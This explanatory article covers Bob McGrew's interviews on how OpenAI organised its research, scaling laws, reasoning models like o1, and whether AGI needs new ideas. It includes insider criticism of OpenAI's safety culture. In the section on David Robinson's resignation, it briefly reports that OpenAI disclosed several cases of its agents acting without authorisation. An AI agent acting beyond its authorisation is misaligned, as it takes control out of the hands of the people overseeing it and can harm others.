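# Bob McGrew on OpenAI's research and the path to AGI

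## McGrew's career and how OpenAI organised its research

Bob McGrew is a software engineer and executive who led research at OpenAI until late 2024. OpenAI is a frontier lab, one of the companies that train the most capable AI models. During McGrew's years there, it built the GPT series of language models, the image generator DALL-E, ChatGPT and finally o1, its first model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Since leaving, he has explained in three long interviews how the lab organised its research and why he thinks the main ideas needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exist. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. McGrew took part in many of the decisions he describes, so he knows things that outside commentators don't, but his reputation also depends on how those decisions are judged.

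The first interview appeared on December 18, 2024, as *Ep 51* (2024) of Unsupervised Learning, a podcast hosted by partners of the venture capital firm Redpoint. Wallstreetcn's *Former OpenAI Chief Scientist* (2024) is a machine-translated transcript of it, and the title wrongly calls McGrew a former chief scientist. Early in 2025 he talked to Garry Tan of the startup accelerator Y Combinator for its *How To Build The AGI Future*, which VoiceTube carries with English subtitles. The third interview, from June 2025, is Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, an episode of the firm's podcast *Training Data*. All the hosts are startup investors. They know the field and ask good questions, many of them about where founders should put their time, but none of the interviews is adversarial.

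### From Palantir to OpenAI

McGrew was at Stanford with Joe Lonsdale, who later co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, and both interned at PayPal in its early days. In *Ep 66* of his podcast, Lonsdale (2023) recalled that Palantir hired McGrew as its second engineer, and that McGrew built and shipped its first products for the intelligence agencies before leading engineering.

He left in 2015 with a theory that robotics would be the first real business to come out of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. To learn the subject, he talked his way into a friend's nonprofit, where he never had a badge and the friend had to let him in. There he taught a robot to play checkers from camera images, picking up a piece and putting it down on another square. The experience was "very fun and super cool, and really far away from any form of commercialization", he told Sequoia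 Capital. He gave up the idea of a startup and joined OpenAI, mainly because it was full of very smart people and he wanted to become an expert.

McGrew worked full-time at OpenAI for just under eight years. In his farewell note, reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup*, he wrote that he had joined in January 2017 and would stay two more months to help his successors. Lonsdale adds a part-time spell in 2016. McGrew announced his departure on September 25, 2024, the date of the Associated Press report *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving* (O'Brien, 2024). His last month was therefore November 2024, which matches the Unsupervised Learning show notes. The host of the December 2024 interview said he had stayed six and a half years, the same figure that Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave for her own service when she resigned on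 the same day as McGrew.

Interviewers introduce McGrew as OpenAI's former chief research officer, but he had held that post only since August 2024, according to the LinkedIn page cited in *All the top OpenAI figures who have left since the 2023 attempt* (Bitter, 2024). A year earlier, Lonsdale had introduced him as vice president of research. Most of what he describes in the interviews happened before he became chief research officer.

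In the note he said it was time to take a break and called o1 the capstone of his work. OpenAI had released an early version, o1-preview, that same month. o1 is a reasoning model. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, which uses trial and reward instead of imitating examples, to produce a long chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes while working towards an answer. When asked in December, McGrew said the timing of his departure was no coincidence. He said he had come with a research programme in mind and it had now produced results, the job was hard, and he preferred to leave the remaining problems to people with fresh enthusiasm. Neither McGrew nor Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hinted at a quarrel. Altman told staff that Mark Chen had long been the planned successor, though the handover had come sooner than expected.

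McGrew has since become an adviser to Murati's new company, Thinking Machines Lab, invested in several AI startups and founded his own, Arda. The U.S. Army announced in *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) that it would swear in McGrew and three other technology executives on June 13, 2025, as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, to serve part-time as senior advisers. A photograph in the U.S. Army Reserve's *Army Reserve Soldiers front and center of Army's new Detachment 201* shows him reciting the oath that day. A year later, in *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026), the U.S. Army credited the four with advice on munitions supply chains, industrial investment, autonomous systems and counter-drone technology, but did not specify their individual contributions.

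### A lab run like a startup

OpenAI began as a nonprofit with AGI as its goal. Its plan was to do a lot of research and write a lot of papers, and McGrew says that he and others knew it was a bad plan. He, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman were startup people, and it "felt painful and a little academic" to them, according to VoiceTube's subtitles, but it was what they could do at the time.

McGrew explains the organisation that grew out of this by contrasting it with two rivals, in what he presents as a caricature. At DeepMind, Demis Hassabis had a big plan and hired researchers to carry it out under his direction. Google Brain, Google's research group, recreated academia inside a company. It hired talented people, gave them lots of resources and no instructions, and hoped that amazing products would come out of it. McGrew adds that such products did emerge, though not necessarily at Google.

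McGrew says OpenAI had no central plan, but its research leaders had opinions. Early on, these came mainly from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and also from Dario Amodei, who now runs the rival lab Anthropic. One example McGrew gives is that researchers had to show how their ideas improved with scale, that is, with more computation and more data. The same requirement could apply to both robotics and language projects, which helps explain how a lab without a central plan could still end up making one very large bet. In the December interview, he added that the leaders also tried to find the problem each strong researcher would fight for over years. They did this even for researchers nobody had yet recognised as exceptional.

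McGrew's caricatures of the two rival labs should not carry much weight. He worked at neither, and the labs chose more similar problems than he suggests. OpenAI and DeepMind, for example, both set out to beat people at complicated video games at about the same time. Researchers at Google, including some at Brain, invented the transformer, the neural network design that every GPT model uses. The academic style he found inadequate therefore produced what OpenAI most needed. OpenAI was better at adopting the design and scaling it up, which fits his description of leaders who had opinions about scale.

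### Titles, credit and trust

Engineers and researchers at OpenAI shared one title, "member of technical staff". The practice predates McGrew, who believes it was Brockman's idea. At a classic lab such as Google Brain, he told Sequoia Capital, people with doctorates did research while software engineers handled data and implementation, and the researchers did not feel able to do that hands-on work themselves. McGrew thinks this made the research worse, because nobody understands the systems side of an idea without writing the code. His example of the better approach is Alec Radford, who created the first GPT. Radford wrote his own programs for scraping data, studied the data closely, and asked what it made possible. The shared title later helped people without doctorates, including Radford and Aditya Ramesh, who built DALL-E.

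McGrew says that for a long time OpenAI had hardly any titles apart from chief executive, and that everyone knew who the great researchers were anyway. As the company grew, it added senior titles. Barret Zoph, who left on the same day as McGrew and Murati, had been a vice president since September 2022, in charge of post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves.

Authorship was a harder problem. In academic science, everybody cites a paper by its first author, so two people who could solve a problem together in half the time have a reason to work separately. OpenAI listed contributors generously, and on one of its early robotics papers it asked readers to "cite as OpenAI", which made the company the first author so that researchers wouldn't compete for that position. McGrew wanted people to seek credit through their reputation inside the lab. He told Sequoia Capital that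 citing the company worked well for a time, but that the lab couldn't always do it and it did not always make sense.

Tan had asked a different question. He had heard that researchers at some other labs had to pool their projects to get computing time, so their papers had long author lists and read like mixtures of different projects. He wanted to know how OpenAI had avoided this. McGrew answered the part about author names. He did not say how OpenAI divided its computing power among competing teams, although computing power takes up most of the research budget at such a company, and a former colleague had complained bitterly about how it was divided the year before.

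The rest of his approach to management comes from Palantir, whose chief executive, Alex Karp, used to say that engineers are artists. McGrew says this is far more true of researchers. An engineering manager can get a long way with a good process and interchangeable people, but a research manager who tries this will smother the private vision that makes someone willing to put up with years of failure. Researchers also differ from one another. Radford liked to work alone late at night, while Sutskever had a gift for ideas that set a direction for other people.

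McGrew relies on trust to get artists to build one thing together. Loyalty hardly matters for everyday coordination, but it does when a manager must ask someone to hand over a beloved project, or to share credit for a breakthrough they could have reached alone because two or three people will get there sooner. McGrew holds that very talented people have "debilitating weaknesses" that everyone around them can see but they cannot, and that when they fail badly, it is nearly always because they avoided something that frightened them. In his view, they will take advice at that moment only from a manager they believe is on their side. He applies this rule even to firing people. Managers often talk this way about themselves, so the little testimony there is from subordinates counts for more. Zoph thanked McGrew in his own farewell note as "an excellent manager and colleague". Farewell notes are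 usually friendly, but Zoph did not have to mention him.

### How the lab came to bet on language models

OpenAI's first big projects did not involve language. One team taught a humanoid robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. Practising on real hardware is slow and troublesome, so the team trained the controlling network in simulation. They made the simulated surroundings complicated enough that the network would have to learn something general, which it could then apply to a physical hand. However, McGrew said in December that simulators handle rigid objects well but do badly with cloth and cardboard, which make up much of what warehouse robots handle.

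Another team worked on Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight in real time. Researchers had used games as stepping stones for decades, from Othello to Go, and McGrew insists that the video games were mathematically harder, if less classy. The team trained a neural network on huge amounts of playing experience and found that it learned and generalised. He calls this the secret idea of the project. The result strengthened the lab's belief that scale was the way to better AI, and the robotics team then adopted the same idea as the key to its work on the robot hand.

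Meanwhile, Radford was experimenting with text. His idea was to train a transformer to guess the next token (a word or piece of a word), over and over. Training of this kind on very large amounts of data is now called pre-training. McGrew says nobody expected such a crude objective to produce coherent writing, and Radford had to persevere for years before it became GPT-1 in 2018. The lab then applied what it had learned from the game and the hand: train on more data, make the data more varied, and look for generalisation. McGrew says this approach led to GPT-2, GPT-3 and then GPT-4.

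The demand for scale could not by itself produce DALL-E, which turns a written description into a picture. Ramesh wanted an image of a pink panda skating on ice, because no such picture could be in the training data and a model that drew one must have combined ideas by itself. After about a year Sutskever brought McGrew a sample and said it was really beginning to work, but McGrew saw only some pink at the top and some white at the bottom. Ramesh took 18 months, perhaps two years, to reach a version that clearly worked. Until then the project depended on his stubbornness and on someone senior being willing to see progress in the samples. McGrew argues that scaling laws help only after that point. These are measured regularities that link a model's performance to the computation, data or parameters that go into it, and there is nothing to measure while the output is a blur.

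These stories are about persistence that paid off, but a lab can also persist with something that doesn't work. *John Schulman on dead ends, scaling RL, and building research institutions*, daily.dev's summary of an interview with Schulman, another co-founder, describes early OpenAI as ragtag and includes Universe among its failed projects. Universe was a platform for training AI on a wide range of games and other software. McGrew mentions no such failures. Schulman's recollections don't contradict McGrew's, but they make it harder to credit the organisation for its successes, since it also produced the failures.

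OpenAI next chose to concentrate on language models and on generative models more broadly, including multimodal ones, which handle images or sound as well as text. McGrew thinks this is the decision outsiders know least about. To make the change, OpenAI shut down exploratory work, along with the robotics and games teams. People had to change jobs in a lab that had encouraged them to try many different approaches. McGrew remembers the choice as controversial, very painful and critical to what followed. It must have been especially hard for him, since he had come into the field because of robots. He says that by 2020, with GPT-3 trained, the rest of the roadmap was fairly obvious to people at OpenAI.

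OpenAI changed its purpose about every 18 months to two years, by McGrew's count. The nonprofit needed money, so it set up a for-profit business despite internal opposition. It then partnered with Microsoft, though some staff thought it was terrible to hand the technology to a tech giant. OpenAI also sold access to its models through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software call them. McGrew suggests this was partly to show that customers wanted the models, because Microsoft may not have seen their value at first. The people who had joined to write papers now worked on a product. McGrew presents most of these changes as necessary, and says that the founders would have liked to build one model that everybody could use as early as 2017, had they known how.

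ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was the last and least planned of these turns. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 and was waiting for a chatbot good enough for its own staff to use every day. The existing version wasn't quite good enough, but Schulman, who helped lead the team, wanted to release it to get experience with outside users. McGrew thought a thousand users would count as a success. The company launched it without a waiting list, and within days was moving computing power away from research to keep the service running. Bitter reported that Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, has said Altman did not tell the board beforehand and that its members learned of the launch from Twitter. If the people running the project expected only a thousand users, that may help explain why nobody thought the board needed to know. Toner gave Altman's failure to tell the board as one of her reasons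 for voting to remove him a year later.

### What other insiders dispute

Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, while McGrew was still running research. Leike and Sutskever had led the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI systems much smarter than humans under human control. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 percent of its computing resources. On leaving, Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted by Lawfare. His account bears on the question McGrew passed over with Tan, though it doesn't contradict McGrew on titles, authorship or how to treat gifted people. A lab whose leaders decide by their own opinions will leave the work they rate lower short of resources, and by Leike's account safety research ran short despite OpenAI's public promise.

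The most recent critic, David Robinson, criticises the startup method itself. Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. According to a Chinese report, 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), he also led the drafting of the company's current rules for handling dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. He resigned in October 2026 with an essay in *The Atlantic*. He argued that OpenAI has thrived by trial and error, which it calls "iterative deployment". It releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. This approach "guarantees periodic failures", he wrote in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), and he argued that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He cited a breach of systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.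 OpenAI had by then disclosed several cases of its agents (models that take a series of actions towards a goal, using software tools or a computer) acting without authorisation.

Robinson says AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep a single human mistake from becoming a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do", he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving the live monitoring of its models.

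Robinson and McGrew agree on nearly all the facts. Both describe a company that tries things early and learns from what happens, and both say this made it successful. McGrew's account of the ChatGPT launch is a clear example of this approach. They disagree about whether it still suits a company whose errors can affect other people's computers. In McGrew's stories, an error leads to a wasted year or a scramble for chips, which fairly described the risks when the product was a blurry image of a panda. The failures Robinson cites happened after McGrew left, so they don't show that the lab was careless while he was there. But they are a reason not to treat his account of how to discover things quickly as a guide to running such a lab now.

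## How pre-training and reasoning turn compute into capability

When OpenAI turned to language models, it was betting that more computation would make them more capable at a fairly predictable rate. McGrew says a lab can use that computation to pre-train a larger model on more text, or to teach a model to reason and then let it work longer on each question. He expected pre-training to slow down and reasoning to produce most of the progress for a while. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published enough about their models to check much of this.

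### What a hundredfold buys

McGrew told Sequoia Capital that "the intelligence of a model is log linear in the amount of compute". Each equal step up in intelligence therefore requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. If one step takes ten times the compute, two steps take a hundred times. He calls this diminishing returns but denies that it is a wall, since anyone who can afford the compute can still take the next step.

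McGrew usually measures progress in GPT generations. In the December 2024 interview that Wallstreetcn transcribed, he said that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 100 times the effective compute of the model before, meaning raw computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. He considers an algorithmic gain of 1.5, 2 or 3 times impressive. Gains of that size still leave a factor of 33 to 67 for hardware. A pre-training run already fills a data centre for months, so the lab has to build a new one, which takes years. He thought people who wondered in 2024 why nothing had followed GPT-4 were forgetting this delay. He told them to expect a model with only ten times the compute first, much as GPT-3.5 had come between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

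The best-known published basis for this way of thinking is by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Most of them worked at OpenAI, and Radford and Amodei were among them. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and measured the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. When they chose the best model size for each compute budget C, the loss L followed a power law:

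L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05, where C₀ is a constant.

Multiplying the compute C by 100 multiplies the loss by 100^−0.05, or 0.79, cutting it by about 21 percent. A second hundredfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 21 percent, so 10,000 times the compute cuts the loss by 37 percent. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect. This gave labs a strong reason to build a bigger model rather than look for a cleverer layout.

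The 21 percent figure depends on which fit is used, though. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) compares the exponent of 0.057 from one of the 2020 fits with values of 0.155 to 0.178 from Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 study of the same question. Part of the difference arises because the Chinchilla formula sets aside a floor of unpredictability in the text that no model can remove, and the larger exponent describes only the loss above that floor. Under that formula, a hundredfold increase in compute cuts the removable part of the loss by a little over half.

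Neither formula includes a measure of intelligence, and McGrew did not say what test he had in mind. Small changes in loss can matter a lot. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured before any reasoning training (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). On OpenAI's current test data, GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's was about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Most users found the two models very different, though their losses differed by only 8 percent.

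### The data wall

Compute is useful in pre-training only if there is text to train on. McGrew told Tan, in the interview on VoiceTube, that there is "definitely" a data wall, meaning that a lab that keeps scaling with the same techniques will at some point run out of text. He thought pre-training was reaching that bottleneck but found it hard to say whether it was there yet.

How soon a lab runs out of training text depends on how fast its need for data grows. Under the 2020 scaling law, data should grow with compute as C^0.27, so 100 times the compute needs only about 3.5 times the text. Chinchilla revised this sharply upwards, finding that data and model size should grow at about the same rate. That means 100 times the compute needs roughly ten times the text, and the stock of good human writing does not grow tenfold every few years.

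McGrew compares AI progress with Moore's law, the long exponential rise in the number of transistors on a chip. He says that exponential is the sum of many small S-curves. Each technique improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off, by which time engineers have found another. His example is Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power. It broke down in the 2000s, but chips kept improving by other means, including Nvidia's. He argues that pre-training was nearing the flat part of its curve and that reasoning was the start of the next one.

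The analogy explains how progress can continue after a technique runs out, but a new technique may not turn up in time. It also makes this wall look more final than it was, because a lab can improve its data as well as add to it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different pairings of public model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better recipes, which include architecture, made it 3.7 times more efficient. Spread evenly over the six years, the recipe gain is about a doubling every three years, well within McGrew's range for algorithms. His estimate seems to leave out the larger gain from data. However, the study's largest runs used 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of what a frontier model needs,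 and methods that help at that size may not help as much at frontier scale.

### Teaching a model to think

Training on more text has another limitation, which McGrew thinks is more basic. People publish the proof, the contract or the finished program, but most of the thinking that led to it stays in their heads. A model trained to imitate text therefore learns from many answers but very little of the reasoning behind them.

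His example is multiplying two five-digit numbers. Most adults can do it, but not instantly. On paper it takes 25 single-digit products, with carrying and adding. A model that has to answer at once must begin with the leading digit of the result, which can depend on carries from all the digits to its right. It also does a nearly fixed amount of computation for each token, which Kaplan and colleagues put at about two arithmetic operations per parameter. If the model can write down the partial products first, its chain of thought serves as a scratch pad and also puts more compute into the answer, because the model repeats that computation for every token it writes.

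Models had shown early signs of this when users told them to think step by step. McGrew argues that imitating the few written examples of human reasoning would not have been enough, and that the model had to find out for itself what kind of thinking works. OpenAI has not published its recipe for o1, but *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes an open version. The model gets a maths problem with a known answer and writes 16 separate attempts, each with its own chain of thought. A program scores the final answers, and the training procedure compares each score with the average of the 16. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and four attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those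 in the wrong attempts less likely. Repeated over many thousands of attempts, this strengthens whatever habits tend to produce right answers, without anyone having to specify them.

The model's ability to backtrack surprised Hunter Lightman, one of the researchers who built o1. He recalled in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* that he had doubted he would ever see a next-token predictor do this. Then he read chains of thought in which the model wrote that something was wrong and went back to look for another way. His colleague Noam Brown explained in the same interview that extra thinking should help most on problems whose solutions are much easier to check than to find. Sudoku is one example. Extra thinking doesn't help with naming the capital of Bhutan, because someone who doesn't know it can't work it out.

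By McGrew's rough estimate, a model that can make good use of a few hours puts about 10,000 times as much compute into its answer as one that answers in a few seconds. Three seconds times 10,000, for example, is 8 hours and 20 minutes. This assumes a steady writing pace on the same hardware. McGrew saw no reason in principle why the methods that had taken models from seconds to minutes should not take them to hours or days, though he thought the scaling would be hard.

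He also stressed that none of this has to wait for a new data centre. A pre-training run needs a whole site for months, whereas a long answer occupies a few existing chips for longer. This is right for a single answer, and it explains how the labs could improve reasoning so quickly. But if a product has hundreds of millions of users who all want hours of thinking, the company does need new data centres, and it pays for the extra compute with every question.

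### What o1 achieved

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave the first public results. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems on average. o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt at each, 83 percent when it made 64 attempts and gave the most common answer, and 93 percent when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 attempts. Accuracy rose steadily when plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale, both for compute used in reinforcement learning and for compute used while answering, so here too each further gain took a multiple of the compute needed for the last one.

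The gains were uneven. Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for maths, programming and data analysis, but not for some natural-language tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reported only modest scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

McGrew went further than the post, saying that by various measures o1 represented 100 times the compute of GPT-4, a full generation, and that people missed this because OpenAI had not named it GPT-5. He gave no calculation, and he was judging a programme he had led. The figure can't refer to the compute used in training. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI scaling, estimates that reinforcement learning in the first reasoning models added something like 1 percent to the compute used in pre-training. McGrew must have meant that o1 performed as well as a model with 100 times GPT-4's pre-training compute would have.

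We can now roughly check that. In the same interview, he wondered how the next step in pre-training, a then hypothetical GPT-4.5, would compare with the progress from reinforcement learning. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 two months later. Anthropic has since scored these models on its capability index, and *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary by oaoage, gives the figures.

| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
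|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text clearly better than the others, and it gained 10 points over GPT-4o. o1 gained 15.5 points with no improvement in pre-training loss. If GPT-4.5 was the tenfold increase in compute McGrew had told people to expect, and if the index rises by the same amount with each such increase, then o1's gain was equivalent to using about 35 times the compute, and o3's about 150 times. Both assumptions are loose, but the effect looks real, and McGrew's hundredfold figure looks like a generous rounding of it.

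### Whether pre-training became a matter of architecture

In June 2025 McGrew said that "the real lever for pre-training in 2025 is improving architectures". He mainly wanted models that cost less to run and could use a longer context (the text a model can take into account at once), rather than models with lower loss, because both changes make long chains of thought more practical. Each new architecture requires pre-training from scratch and then repeating the reasoning training. According to TubeGraph's machine summary, half a year earlier he had called new architectures overhyped because they tend to fail at scale. The two statements are consistent if he was dismissing replacements for the transformer and recommending refinements of it.

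McGrew was largely right that pre-training would step back in 2025. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning, because the two models had about the same loss. GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI explains in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* that applying the new training methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments. It is not public how much of the year's pre-training effort went into architecture.

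Progress in pre-training has since sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted a line to OpenAI's loss data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data as rare confirmation of continued progress from inside a closed lab. New data centres may have caused the acceleration, which would support McGrew's account of a long wait followed by a jump, but better data or better algorithms could produce the same curve.

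Anthropic's experience fits his account less well. Sam McCandlish, who co-led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations per training run, and many took far less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that these include models that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates usually put GPT-4's training at around 2 × 10^25 operations, so these models needed at most about five times as much. By McGrew's arithmetic, one full generation of pre-training beyond GPT-4 should have taken at least 33 times as much, even with a threefold gain from algorithms. Anthropic must have found much larger efficiencies than he allowed for, or got much of the improvement from reinforcement learning, or both. McCandlish's figure leaves out the experiments that precede a final run,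 which also take up data-centre capacity.

### Whether reasoning slowed down

In the same June interview, McGrew also forecast that progress in reasoning would become "slower and slower" as its "overhang" disappeared. The overhang was the compute, data and algorithmic improvements that nobody had yet used because reasoning was new. He said the most interesting difference between o1-preview and o3 was that o3 could use tools, such as running code, in the middle of its chain of thought. OpenAI had known while training o1 that it wanted this, and took about six months to build and release it. McGrew expected later steps to be much less obvious.

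Ord made a more pessimistic case in October 2025. He compared the two o1 charts and noticed that the line for reinforcement learning was only half as steep as the line for thinking time. A hundredfold increase in thinking raised AIME accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Going from 20 to 80 percent through reinforcement learning would therefore take a 10,000-fold increase. He combined this with estimates that a thousandfold increase in thinking improves performance about as much as a hundredfold increase in training. On those figures, McGrew's eight-hour answer is equivalent to about one and a third GPT generations of progress, and matching a single generation through reinforcement learning alone would take a millionfold increase.

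Labs could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning because they started from almost nothing. In Ord's illustration, using ten times more reinforcement learning for o3 than for o1 raises the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had already reached that point in July 2025. Ord concluded that cheap scaling of reinforcement learning was nearly over. That left longer thinking, which a company has to pay for each time somebody uses the model.

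The experiments by Khatri and colleagues support the shape of his argument but also show a way around it. In more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, they found that success on held-out maths problems follows an S-curve as reinforcement learning continues:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. The formula holds for a fixed model and fixed training data, and the ceiling moves when the lab changes its methods. Computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. Ord's estimates extend the trend of one family of models on one exam, but a lab stuck on one curve can try to move to another, as in McGrew's picture of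 Moore's law, though on a much smaller scale.

Progress in the models themselves did not slow in 2026, contrary to one reading of McGrew's and Ord's arguments. In January, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reported that more compute for reinforcement learning was still producing major gains. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a benchmark of advanced mathematics, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the puzzles on which o1 had done only moderately well. OpenAI credited the combination of pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work.

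It is harder to know whether reasoning training on its own gives less than it used to, because the underlying models were improving so fast. Ivanov makes the best attempt to separate the two in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, where he compares openly released reasoning models with the same pre-training loss. Their scores on a broad capability index still rose over time, at 52 percent of the speed of the best open models overall, with a plausible range from 35 to 75 percent. So about half of that progress came from something other than lower pre-training loss. He warns that the result may not apply to the closed labs.

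The division is partly artificial. *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* quotes Brown's argument that a pre-trained model needs a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps it much, which is why reasoning could not have been built on GPT-2. Pachocki likewise says the other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pre-training. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that pre-training loss leaves out what reinforcement learning adds. He and Pachocki were arguing about whether labs should use pre-training loss to limit themselves, and both can be right. McGrew treated reasoning as taking over when gains from pre-training flatten, but in 2026 the labs were improving both at once, and a better base model gave reinforcement learning more ability to build on.

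## Whether AGI needs another fundamental idea, and what he says about risk

More broadly, McGrew claims that AI needs no new ideas as fundamental as pre-training and reasoning, only better and bigger versions of existing ones. Some of his former OpenAI colleagues disagree, for reasons that also bear on safety, which he discusses much less.

### The claim and the 2020 roadmap

In June 2025, McGrew told his hosts at Sequoia Capital that he thinks people looking back from 2030 or 2035 will see three fundamental concepts behind ever more intelligent machines: language models that use transformers, scaled-up pre-training of those models, and reasoning. Increasing multimodal ability will run through all three. He expects much difficult refinement but no new fundamental concept, even by 2035. "I think I'm right. I kind of hope I'm wrong", he added, because being wrong would be more fun. The episode's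 title says that the breakthroughs needed for AGI have already been made, which goes slightly further than McGrew, who left open whether the result in 2035 would be AGI or something else.

McGrew bases his argument on what he saw at OpenAI in 2020. The lab had trained GPT-3 but not released it, and he, Amodei, Sutskever, Radford and others were looking at what it could do. They thought it was fairly obvious that they would scale up pre-training to get GPT-4 and add modalities until a model could use a computer. They were also beginning to experiment with test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. When Anthropic later released a model that could operate a computer, friends asked McGrew if he had expected it. He had, because OpenAI had worked on the idea before Anthropic's founders left. One of the two people on that project went to Anthropic, and the other developed Operator,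 OpenAI's version.

The story is good evidence that insiders could see several years ahead, though they didn't all expect the same things. In a spring 2026 interview in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki says he had expected video generation to take off before text, and had thought OpenAI would need to make trade-offs to keep its long-term research on text going. This doesn't contradict McGrew's list, because Pachocki was talking about which technology would break through first, but the future was probably less obvious than it looks in hindsight.

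The bigger difficulty is extrapolating from 2020 to 2035. In 2020 the researchers knew that GPT-3 couldn't see images or work through a problem before answering. A roadmap for filling known gaps can hold for five years and still be a poor guide to gaps that nobody has noticed yet. The 2020 roadmap also set out goals more than methods. In the interview transcribed by Wallstreetcn, McGrew recalled that in 2021 his colleagues knew they needed reinforcement learning on language models but were still trying to make it work. o1 appeared three years later.

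The claim also does not fit easily with his own comparison to Moore's law, in which new techniques replace exhausted ones. If reasoning levels off too, something else has to take over, and ten years is a long time to go without it. McGrew could call the replacement a refinement, but then almost anything could count as one. He treats reasoning as fundamental and tool use during reasoning as an obvious improvement, but gives no rule for distinguishing them.

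A fair test of McGrew's view would set the criteria in advance. He would have been wrong if the leading models of 2035 learn mainly by changing their own parameters as they work, using a method unlike either next-token prediction or rewarded chains of thought. If they are recognisable descendants of today's models with longer contexts, better training data and more compute, he would have been right.

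### The case for a missing idea

Sutskever was there in 2020 and has drawn the opposite conclusion. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks the field is now returning to research, but with much bigger computers. In his view, another hundredfold increase in scale, which is one GPT generation in McGrew's terms, would certainly make a difference, but he doesn't believe it would transform everything.

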